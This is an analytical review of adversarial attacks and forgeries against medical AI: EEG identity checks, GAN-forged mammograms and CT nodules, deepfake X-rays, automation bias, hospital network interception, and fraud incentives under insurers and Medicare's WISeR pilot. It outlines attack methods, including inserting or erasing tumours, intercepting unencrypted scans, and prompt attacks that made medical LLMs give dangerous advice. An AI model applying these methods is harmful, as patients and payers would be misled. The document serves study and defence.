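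The speller study, both early network studies and *SW-ProxyCE* all come from the same university in Wuhan, and Dongrui Wu is an author of each. Three of those four papers and *AERIAL* use the same recordings of nine people imagining movements. Rehman and Shafique, working in Abu Dhabi, independently confirm that white-box attacks work on these networks, but they do not show that the attacks would work on other people or in live use.

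### Identity checks that accept strangers

Some developers propose using EEG in place of a password. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attacked identity checks that compare how activity at different electrodes varies together. Their attacker has someone's EEG recording, submits altered versions under another person's name and learns only whether the system accepts each one. A program tries eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing two electrodes' signals, and gradually favours those that work.

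The researchers set each system to reject about one in ten genuine attempts. The table shows how often each system accepted an impostor, with ranges across datasets.

| Activity during the recording | Unaltered recording | Altered recording |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Watching rapidly flashed images | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% |

The resting-state check fails even without an attack, as the first column shows. It accepted altered recordings up to 86% of the time, but altering a recording made acceptance slightly less likely. One person's resting EEG varies so much from moment to moment that it overlaps with other people's. These systems even accepted unaltered recordings of people doing a different task 46% of the time.

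The attack helped a little against checks that use flashed images and hardly at all against those that use imagined movement. A stronger method, which trains a network to produce the alterations, got past one imagined-movement check 11% of the time, mainly because six of the 20 people were easy to impersonate. The program that chose among the alterations also had 1,000 attempts per session, which a system that locks after a few failures would not allow.

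### Implants and stimulators

None of these experiments tested an implanted interface or a closed-loop stimulator, a device that senses brain activity and delivers electrical pulses in response. In their review *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) warn that security research lags well behind the devices that read or stimulate the brain, the first of which are now passing clinical trials.

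Tapal and Bagley credit Pycroft and colleagues with the word "brainjacking", meaning hostile manipulation of an implanted stimulator. An attacker who can change a stimulator's settings does not need to fool a model. Bagley and colleagues also describe attacks that use an electromagnetic pulse, typically from within about a metre, to make a chip skip instructions or security checks. These are faults in the electronics, so results about adversarial examples are of little help in estimating how likely they are.

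The scalp results don't establish whether implants are vulnerable or safe. Electrodes inside the skull record a different signal, and an attacker can't easily add anything to it before it reaches the device. If the implant sends its recordings to software outside the body, that software may be easier to reach. A closed-loop stimulator's pulses change the brain activity it records next, so one wrong output could affect the following ones. Only a test with the loop running, rather than one on stored data, would show whether the error grows or dies out.

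### A patient with no other way to communicate

Most speller users would notice an attack quickly because the wrong letter appears on the screen. Zhang and colleagues expect them to stop using the speller. Someone who can speak or move could then report the fault.

A person with advanced ALS may have no way to communicate except through the speller. If the attack continues, other people read sentences that the patient did not write, and the patient can only try to correct them through the same speller. If the patient gives up, doctors may conclude that the patient can no longer communicate. Observers would find it hard to distinguish the effects of the attack from those of fatigue, a badly placed electrode or the progress of the disease. Dutta argued that a speller needs a built-in way to prove who is writing before anyone treats it as an official channel of communication.

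An attacker could also leave the speller alone until an important moment. Changing a single "no" to "yes", perhaps in answer to a question about treatment, may give the patient and family no chance to notice, whereas a long false message gives them many. A carer who asks the same question twice, with the answers in different positions, would catch random errors, but a targeted attack that adjusts to the new positions could produce the same wrong answer both times.

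Seeing the mistake may not help someone using a wheelchair or exoskeleton, because the device may already have moved. Doctors also use the P300 and SSVEP to look for signs of awareness in patients who do not respond. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their method would need little modification to attack such a test, though they did not try it. During such an attack, the patient would see no wrong letter and could not object to the result.

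## Trials with clinicians and inside a hospital

In most of the laboratory attacks, the altered file goes straight into a model without anyone looking at it, but in a hospital a doctor usually looks at the scan too and can overrule the software. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker changed. If the perturbation is invisible, the doctor still sees the patient's real anatomy and only has to notice that the software's answer doesn't fit it. If the attacker has added or erased a tumour, the doctor sees false evidence that matches the software's answer.

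For this reason Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expected experts to catch invisible noise fairly easily and considered altered anatomy the harder test. Like Finlayson and colleagues, they thought an entirely different image would be easier to catch, because doctors would see that it clashed with the patient's notes.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

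Zhou and colleagues used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a classifier to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without, then made the forgeries with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network that alters images is trained against a discriminator network that distinguishes altered images from real ones. They trained one generator to make normal mammograms look cancerous and another to make cancerous ones look normal.

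This method has no perturbation budget, so the generator may change a pixel by any amount as long as the result looks like a mammogram. A good forgery should also mislead any competent reader, human or machine, so in principle the attacker doesn't need the target's weights or a substitute model.

On real test images, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 and correctly labelled 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 normal ones. When the team tested it on altered versions of the 363 correctly labelled images, its output changed for 251 (69.1%). Erasing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked on 209 of 319. The classifier had already missed 30 of the 74 real cancers, and this bias towards "normal" probably made erasing cancer easier and adding it harder.

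As with the ECG attack that imitated the signs of a heart attack, the classifier arguably read these altered images correctly, but the patient would still get a wrong diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast-imaging specialists to label each image as real, not real or unsure, without making a diagnosis. The specialists first read 436 images, about half of them altered. For training, they looked at 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, with no further explanation. They then read 440 new images.

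| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After | Real images accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that training showed promise. The reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved, classifying 75% of all images correctly, up from 67%. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images but also rejected half of the real ones, and the least experienced reader got worse overall.

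Scores also depended on image resolution. At a lower resolution and before training, the most experienced reader spotted 61% of the altered images instead of 29%, while the reader with 13 years' experience spotted 31% instead of 51%. A radiologist's success with one set of forgeries therefore poorly predicts their success with another.

### Nodules in CT scans

Zhou's readers judged only authenticity, so their results don't show what they would have diagnosed. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose lung scans without telling them that some were forged.

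A CT scan shows the body in three dimensions as a stack of image slices, so a forged nodule has to look right in every slice. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One GAN was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, large enough to suggest cancer, and another on harmless ones under 3 mm. The program then adds noise similar to the scan's own and blends the cube back in.

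The radiologists read 30 scans with inserted nodules, 30 with their nodules removed and 20 that were untouched. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with inserted nodules and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with removed nodules. They made only one error in 60 readings of the untouched scans. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise where a nodule had been. As a group, they thought that a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

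These counts come from the results table for whole patients. The paper's summary success rates differ between its introduction (99% for insertion and 94% for removal) and its results section (99.2% and 95.8%).

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. According to the introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with insertions and 87% of those with removals, while the results section gives 70% and 90%. Each percentage is based on three radiologists reading five scans, so a single reading changes it by nearly seven points and all four figures are rough. Both versions suggest that the warning helped with insertions but did little for removals, where a suspicious reader sees only ordinary-looking lung and has no nodule to examine.

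The team also tested the software that had won a million-dollar lung cancer detection contest in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 scans where cancer had been inserted and missed it in 26 of the 30 where it had been removed. The paper's text describes the software as completely fooled, but the table shows that it still flagged four patients. People and software failed on mostly the same scans, so using one to check the other would have caught few of the forgeries.

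Machine learning made these forgeries more convincing. For comparison, Mirsky and colleagues automatically pasted real nodules into 10 healthy scans and mixed these scans with 10 genuine cancer scans. One of the radiologists identified all 10 altered scans but also called three genuine ones fake. The pasted nodules had mismatched noise and cut across airways, faults the GAN avoids by taking the surrounding tissue into account.

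### Newer image generators

Zhou's and Mirsky's teams had to train their own GANs on medical scans, but general-purpose image generators can now produce X-rays from a text prompt. A team led by Tordjman (2026) showed 17 radiologists a mix of real X-rays and ones made by GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images, then said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

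Before the radiologists knew that some images were fake, only 41% had identified AI-generated images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes clear that this is a share of the readers, which corresponds to seven of the 17. Once they knew, the radiologists sorted real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised medical generator, mean accuracy was 70%. Years of experience made no difference.

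JUCM reported that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays. Accurately diagnosing what an image showed was therefore not enough to tell whether it was fake.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested newer generators from OpenAI and Google. They made some fakes from a written description alone, and others by having the generator add a disease to a real, normal chest X-ray. Four radiologists, with 4 to 20 years of experience, judged 1,280 fakes and 320 real X-rays of patients with the same diseases.

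The radiologists spotted 56.1% of the fakes made from text but only 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray, a method that resembles what a dishonest claimant could do with their own scan. They also agreed less with one another about the fakes made from a real X-ray. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.13 on those fakes and 0.31 on the ones made from text.

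Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out 79.1% of the OpenAI fakes and 84.4% of the Google ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The flaws were therefore often visible, but a doctor at work rarely has a matching image known to be real.

Results from other kinds of scan vary widely:

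- Two breast-imaging fellows were right about 77% and 73% of images in *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026).
- Two neuroradiologists recognised 19.3% of synthetic MRI scans in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* but also labelled 16.7% of the real ones synthetic, so they did little better than chance.
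- Observers in *PanoDiff-SR* (2025) were right about 68.5% of dental X-rays and counted 38.9% of the real ones as fake.

Rules of thumb for spotting fake X-rays can also mislead. Tordjman advised looking for images that are too perfect, with overly smooth bones and very symmetrical lungs. But radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) mistook some real X-rays for fakes because the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. Patients with such devices are often the ones who most need their X-rays read promptly.

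### What people and networks look at

An invisible perturbation can mislead a network without changing a doctor's reading partly because the two use different parts of the image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes.

Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and said whether each breast contained a cancer. For every exam and reader, the researchers picked one of nine blur levels at random, from none to severe. They gave the same exams to neural networks at all nine levels. Since no radiologist saw an exam twice, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of blur from everything else:

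P(reader reports cancer) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns a score into a probability, as in the linear classifier described earlier. The term b stands for the type of lesion, μ for the particular case, ν for the reader's own habits with that type of lesion, and γ for the effect of a given amount of blur on that type of lesion. A negative γ means blur makes the reader less likely to report cancer.

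Blur made both radiologists and networks less accurate for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. When Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed equally sensitive to blur.

Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were therefore using fine detail in areas the radiologists hadn't marked. They didn't need this detail, because networks trained on blurred images separated cancerous from healthy breasts about as well as those trained on unblurred images.

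This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that medical models can be sensitive to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. A faint perturbation across healthy tissue could change the network's output without affecting a radiologist who looks at the shape of the mass. The support is indirect, though, because Makino and colleagues removed detail from the images and did not compute an attack. Their exams also included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, too few to rule out a small effect on radiologists.

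### Doctors who follow a wrong answer

A radiologist whose own reading is unaffected by an attack may still defer to the software. This tendency, called automation bias, weakens the argument that experts would easily catch an attack that uses invisible noise.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

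In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real errors made by a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, reading each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

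Trainees were certain that these vessels were normal in 63.3% of their readings without the software and 23.3% with it, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with it instead of 9. The false marks did not change how often very experienced neuroradiologists were certain that the vessels were normal. Some readers said that for legal reasons they would find it hard to ignore a positive result even if they doubted it. Hospitals still have a good reason to let doctors rely on the software, because trainees found all of the true aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it.

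The least experienced residents were also the most vulnerable in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read written breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%, while advanced residents did so in 89.3%, down from 90.7%. The residents saw no images, so they could not check the reports' findings.

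Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays despite such a warning.

Evidence also suggests that doctors can be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist checked a first reading by either a person or an AI system. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found, and final accuracy was lower with the AI than with a human first reader (80.8% vs. 85.0%). Such scepticism would help against an attack, but a hospital would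 need to keep a full second reading by a person, and many buyers hope the software will save that work.

None of these errors came from an attack. Ordinary errors are often easy to understand, as when a model mistakes a loop in a vessel for an aneurysm. An attacked model might mark disease in a place that looks clearly normal, and a doctor could reject that more easily than an ordinary error. But if an attack made the model label a subtle cancer "normal", the doctor would have no mark to question.

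### How well small panels represent routine work

Most of the readers who looked for fakes knew they were doing so, which can make people suspicious of real images. Before showing any altered mammograms, Zhou and colleagues gave their five readers 100 real ones without saying whether they were real. Three of the readers accepted only 53% to 60% of them as real. Clinics also see far fewer fakes than these experiments contained. In Wang's study, 80% of the images were fake.

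The share of forgeries matters because false alarms outnumber correct ones when forgeries are rare. Wang's radiologists spotted 45.0% of fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of real X-rays. If a hospital took 100,000 X-rays and 100 were forged, radiologists with those rates would catch 45 forgeries and raise about 7,600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 170 would be right. The radiologists would soon stop raising alarms and would then miss more forgeries.

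The readers' task was also harder than it would be in a clinic. They generally had no earlier scans for comparison and no patient to examine, and Wang's team had cropped the X-rays and converted them to ordinary image files. In practice, a biopsy might expose a tumour inserted into a scan before a surgeon removed part of a lung. A tumour erased from a scan is more dangerous in this respect, because a normal result gives nobody a reason to order another test.

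Mirsky's first trial was the closest to routine work because the radiologists made diagnoses without being warned about forgeries, but 60 of its 80 scans were forged. Mirsky and colleagues argued that more readers would probably not have changed the result, because their three agreed so closely. But those readers agreed about what the scans showed. Their scores varied widely when they had to judge whether scans were authentic, as readers' scores did in Zhou's and Tordjman's studies. Panels of two or three readers, like the one that compared altered ECGs, are also too small to represent a profession.

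The panels are too small and artificial to show how often hospital doctors would detect forgeries. But in all of them radiologists missed many good forgeries, even after a warning, and busier doctors without a warning would probably do no better by eye alone. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* therefore advises hospitals to check where an outside scan came from and whether it fits the patient's history before acting on it.

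### Getting to the scans

These attacks require someone to alter a scan before the doctor reads it. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues gained access to its radiology network from inside the building and intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy on its way to the image archive. The paper's abstract says they also manipulated scans on the network, but the detailed account describes only the interception.

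The team succeeded because the hospital's systems sent the scan without effective encryption. Staff passwords crossed the same network unprotected. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. Some older scanners and archives cannot encrypt it.

None of these weaknesses involves machine learning. An intruder could use them to delete scans, swap two patients' files or demand a ransom without knowing anything about neural networks. Machine learning becomes important when the intruder wants to change a scan convincingly and automatically in the short time before a radiologist opens it. Adding an invisible perturbation requires the same access to the file, plus the diagnostic model or a good substitute for it.

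Encryption and tighter access controls would block many outsiders, whatever kind of alteration they planned, and a digital signature added by the scanner could reveal later changes. Encryption would not stop patients from altering their own X-rays before submitting them, because they have legitimate access to the files.

The test covered one hospital, before 2020, so it cannot show how many hospitals are vulnerable to such an intrusion now. Mirsky and colleagues also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers that anyone could reach over the internet. The problem was therefore not limited to one hospital, though an intruder could not necessarily break into every server they could reach.

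## Who would gain, and what fraud and incident records show

Doctors, insurers and drug companies handle scans in their ordinary work, so they can alter one without breaking into a network. Each of them can also gain or lose money depending on a model's output for a scan. Finlayson and colleagues built much of their 2018 preprint around this point. A year later, three of them and researchers from Harvard Law School and the MIT Media Lab put the case to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*.

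### Three parties with something to gain

American insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes that record each diagnosis and procedure. Some codes pay more than others, and an insurer that refuses a claim saves the whole amount. Insurers often require a particular test as proof before they pay. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would soon require a model to confirm some diagnoses too, and described how a provider, an insurer and a drug company could each exploit such models.

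A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer responds to such cases by running every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for its removal. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb the photographs so that the classifier labels them as melanoma, and continue performing unnecessary operations.

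In the insurer's scenario, government guidelines might oblige the insurer to pay for a vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel from inside the eye, whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer can't change that rule, but it could perturb the images of mild cases so that the model doesn't detect the disease.

The third party is a company testing a cancer drug. Trials often use the size of tumours on scans as a secondary measure of whether a drug works, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might one day want a model to measure the tumours. The company could then perturb the scans so that the model's output shows a good response. The preprint cites an estimate that the median revenue of a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

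The dermatologist's scheme is the most convincing of the three. The drug company's invisible perturbation doesn't change the tumour in the image, so anyone who measured it by hand would get the true size. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the company could succeed even if the images later became public. They are right that nobody would see the tampering, but a second measurement could still reveal it. The insurer's scheme could be exposed in a similar way, because the eye doctor still has the original photograph and a patient who appeals has good reason to produce it. The dermatologist controls the camera, the file and the claim. The main independent evidence is the removed tissue, and an insurer would have to ask for the laboratory reports and notice that too many of the samples were benign.

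### Upcoding

Upcoding is billing for a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive procedure than the case supports. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues called it rampant and mentioned related practices such as exaggerating how long a patient was under anaesthetic. The preprint cites a finding that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time.

Nobody has a firm figure for what this costs. The preprint puts all medical fraud in the United States at up to $272 billion in 2011, while the *Science* paper calls it a $250 billion industry, and both cite the same 2014 journal article. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* gives two estimates for 2019, over $100 billion from a trade association that assumes 3% of health spending and almost $400 billion from those who assume 10%. Estimates that differ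 by a factor of nearly four can't be based on much direct measurement. They also cover every kind of fraud, including kickbacks, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of upcoding in particular.

The most instructive example in *Science* concerns billing for metabolic syndrome, a diagnosis for people who have several related conditions, such as high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the separate conditions instead when a patient had obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for metabolic syndrome and obesity together. Every code on the resulting claim is true, but the doctor has left out another true code because of how the insurer's system reacts to it.

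Finlayson and colleagues treat creative billing as a precursor of adversarial attack because a black-box attacker works in much the same way, adjusting the input until the output improves. In the preprint, they wrote that upcoding could arguably count as an adversarial attack already. Finlayson defended the comparison in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) when the *Science* paper came out. He pointed out that Dalvi and colleagues had named fraud detection alongside spam in 2004, and that researchers had begun to define an adversarial example by who supplies it and why, however simple the method. Providers seemed to find profitable combinations of codes by accident or trial and error, which he admitted was "fairly boring" as a technique.

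Billing fraud may become more sophisticated. According to Finlayson, hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and he knew of providers investing in software to optimise it. A hospital's past claims, together with the insurer's response to each, are also good training data for a substitute model. A program could use that model to find the codes most likely to earn a high payment, and the hospital would then submit only those.

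The comparison is better evidence of a motive for attacks than of the method attackers would use. If any input shaped to get a favorable result from an algorithm counts as an attack, then attacks on medical software happen every day, but a hospital learns very little from that about perturbed scans. The metabolic syndrome example fits the term even less well, because the insurer's system reaches the right answer if the patient's policy covers the treatment.

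### Why not send in another patient's mole?

A cheat could skip the mathematics and submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and his colleagues gave three replies to this objection.

The identity check described earlier would catch a borrowed photograph but not a perturbed one. The *Science* paper describes an escalation in which fraudsters start with photographs of other patients' moles and turn to perturbations only after insurers respond with audits and identity checks. On this account, a perturbation is worth the trouble only when the insurer already checks identity, because otherwise a borrowed photograph is the easier fraud.

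The reply about borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, is stronger. Suppose a dermatologist photographs 1,000 moles a year, and the classifier would label 50 of them malignant and score another 100 just below its threshold. Perturbing only those 100 photographs would triple the number of paid removals, and no single photograph would look wrong to an auditor. The insurer could still catch the fraud by comparing dermatologists, since a removal rate three times the normal one would stand out.

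The remaining reply is that some manipulations are easy to deny. In the FAQ, Finlayson argued that doctors and companies would hesitate to submit plainly fraudulent images, partly for technical reasons but probably more for legal and moral ones. He thought many would be comfortable rotating or rescaling an image, or choosing the most favourable of several. Rotation alone can change a network's output, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

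But this supports only the mild methods. The *Science* paper describes computed noise as overt fraud, and a doctor would find it hard to explain having attack software on the office computer. Choosing among photographs is deniable, needs no gradients and may be quite effective. If a classifier would approve one in five photographs of a doubtful mole, and the photographs were independent, the chance that at least one of five passes would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real photographs of one mole resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller, and the doctor would need a way to predict which one will pass.

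Fraudsters have since become able to use image generators as well. Wang and colleagues used one to add signs of disease to real, normal chest X-rays, and radiologists detected only about a third of the edited images. Such an edit could mislead a human auditor as well as the insurer's model. Whether it would pass an identity check probably depends on how much of the original image the generator keeps.

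### What Finlayson conceded in 2019

Finlayson didn't think adversarial attacks were close to being the biggest worry about medical machine learning. He was more concerned about models being used on new patient populations, models learning the wrong signal, discrimination and overdiagnosis. He wrote the paper partly because senior people at hospitals and insurance companies, who were investing heavily in the technology, generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples.

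He also conceded that attacks on imaging systems were hypothetical. Insurers used machine learning for the first review of claims, but he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals. He expected this to change as the FDA approved more image-reading products. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

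Anyone buying such a system can usefully ask, as the FAQ suggests, whether the people who send in the data want a different answer from the people who run the model. The answer is usually no in a hospital that runs a chest X-ray model on its own patients, but a dentist who sends X-rays to an insurer to get paid may well want a different answer from the insurer.

### Dental insurers

That second arrangement now exists. MIT News' *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence* describes software from Overjet, a company founded by MIT alumni, that marks cavities and measures bone loss on dental X-rays. Overjet also sells to insurers. It advertises a system that reviews claims for more than 350 procedure codes and automatically approves those that meet an insurer's guidelines, and it says that dental insurers covering 100 million members trust it. Overjet's slides on the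 National Academies website show X-rays and dentists' notes among the inputs. According to Dentistry Today, the software enhances and annotates the X-rays for claims that people still review.

These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and they don't show how often an X-ray reading alone decides a claim. But Finlayson's concession no longer holds for dentistry, because dentists submit images they took themselves, and software that reads such images helps determine whether the insurer pays.

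Other dental software flags doubtful claims for people to check. InsuranceNewsNet's promotional piece *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy* describes a program that has screened claims for deep cleaning below the gum line since 2023.

Dentists are getting their own image-reading software. In September 2026, Trust AI (2026) linked an FDA-cleared dental image reader to practice-management software in an announcement titled "Trust AI Just Made Your X-Ray Fight the Insurance Company." Checking that an X-ray shows the problem clearly before sending it is good practice. The same tool would also let a dentist take several X-rays and submit the one a machine would rate as worst, the mild, deniable kind of manipulation that Finlayson expected.

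Many dental X-rays are borderline cases. Overjet reports in its slides that agreement between human reviewers is only 60%, though this figure helps sell its product and may overstate the disagreement. If the figure is roughly right, a reviewer who doubted a dentist's reading would often struggle to prove it wrong. Computed noise is a less likely tool here, because Overjet's software crops and brightens poor images, which might disturb a faint perturbation, and a single filling or deep cleaning brings in little money for the effort of attacking a model that the dentist can't inspect.

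### Medicare's hired reviewers

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began using private technology companies to screen some treatments in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Doctors there must either ask for approval in advance or accept a review before payment for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare spent $12.3 billion on these services nationwide in 2024, or 5.3% of its spending on doctors and outpatient care, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

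The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. That share is up to 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. The article also reports that the actuary of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible." KFF found that an encounter involving a nerve stimulator cost Medicare $17,200 on average in 2024. At 25%, one refusal could earn the company about $4,300, before any discount or adjustment for quality.

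CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out some restraints. A clinician must review every refusal, the company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, and CMS withholds or takes back the money if an appeal succeeds. The company also pays for handling repeat requests, so careless refusals cost it money.

This resembles the scenario in the 2018 preprint, where an insurer had to perturb images because it had no other way to change a trusted model's answer. A WISeR company, however, runs the software itself. If it wanted more refusals, it could make its tool stricter or its reviewers less generous, without needing adversarial examples.

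A dishonest provider would have more use for an adversarial input, though probably not an altered image. For arthroscopic debridement, a knee operation, CMS's guide for providers lists reports of standing X-rays and MRI results as documentation to submit. CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) includes a code for refusing the operation because the radiologic documentation is insufficient, and the American College of Radiology, in its *WISeR Model Checklist*, tells providers to send imaging reports. If a reviewer has only the report, a perturbed scan would matter only if it had already misled the radiologist who wrote the report. Some services may still involve actual images, since the CMS guide lists "imaging, as applicable" for one treatment for facial nerve pain.

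Attacks can also change text. A figure in the *Science* paper shows a hypothetical model that scores a patient's risk of opioid abuse from the doctor's notes. Changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" moves the score from high to low, though the notes mean roughly the same thing. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a well-meaning doctor doing this for a patient who badly needed the drug. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes cruder damage to newer systems. After attacks altered their prompts or training, the models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

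Three features of WISeR would help a provider who wanted to probe the software. First, WISeR companies must give detailed reasons for a refusal, and a provider may resubmit as often as it likes. In 2019, by contrast, Finlayson found that most clinicians got no formal feedback on why insurers refused their claims. Second, a clinician must review an advance request before it is refused, but the rule doesn't cover approvals, which are what a cheat wants. Third, CMS planned to exempt providers who submit at least ten requests and have enough of them approved. The exemption would last at least a year or so, with no more than ten checks of the provider's records annually. If a provider skips the advance request, a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

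The pilot has reduced the use of these services. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country from January to June. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to baseline and the other services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, who led the study with Michael Barnett, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

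Cohen (2026) was harsher in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for the program's records, and Cohen wrote that they showed widespread delays and denials of care and included reports of patient harm. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) reviewed a later batch of letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial, but noted that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

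Delays and doubtful refusals give honest doctors a reason to word their claims to suit the model that reviews them. Finlayson cited research in which a sizeable group of physicians thought manipulating claims was necessary to provide good care. Such a doctor is unlikely to compute an adversarial perturbation, but may well buy software that suggests the phrases most likely to win approval.

### Looking for a confirmed attack

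In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context." They cited no search of incident records to support this. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said more generally that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact in the wild.

That null result is for 2019 and can't settle the question for 2026. Hanson and KFF mention no perturbed input in their accounts of WISeR, but they were writing about payments and delays and had no reason to look for one. Answering the question properly would require searching the FDA's device recalls and adverse-event reports, the medical advisories from CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

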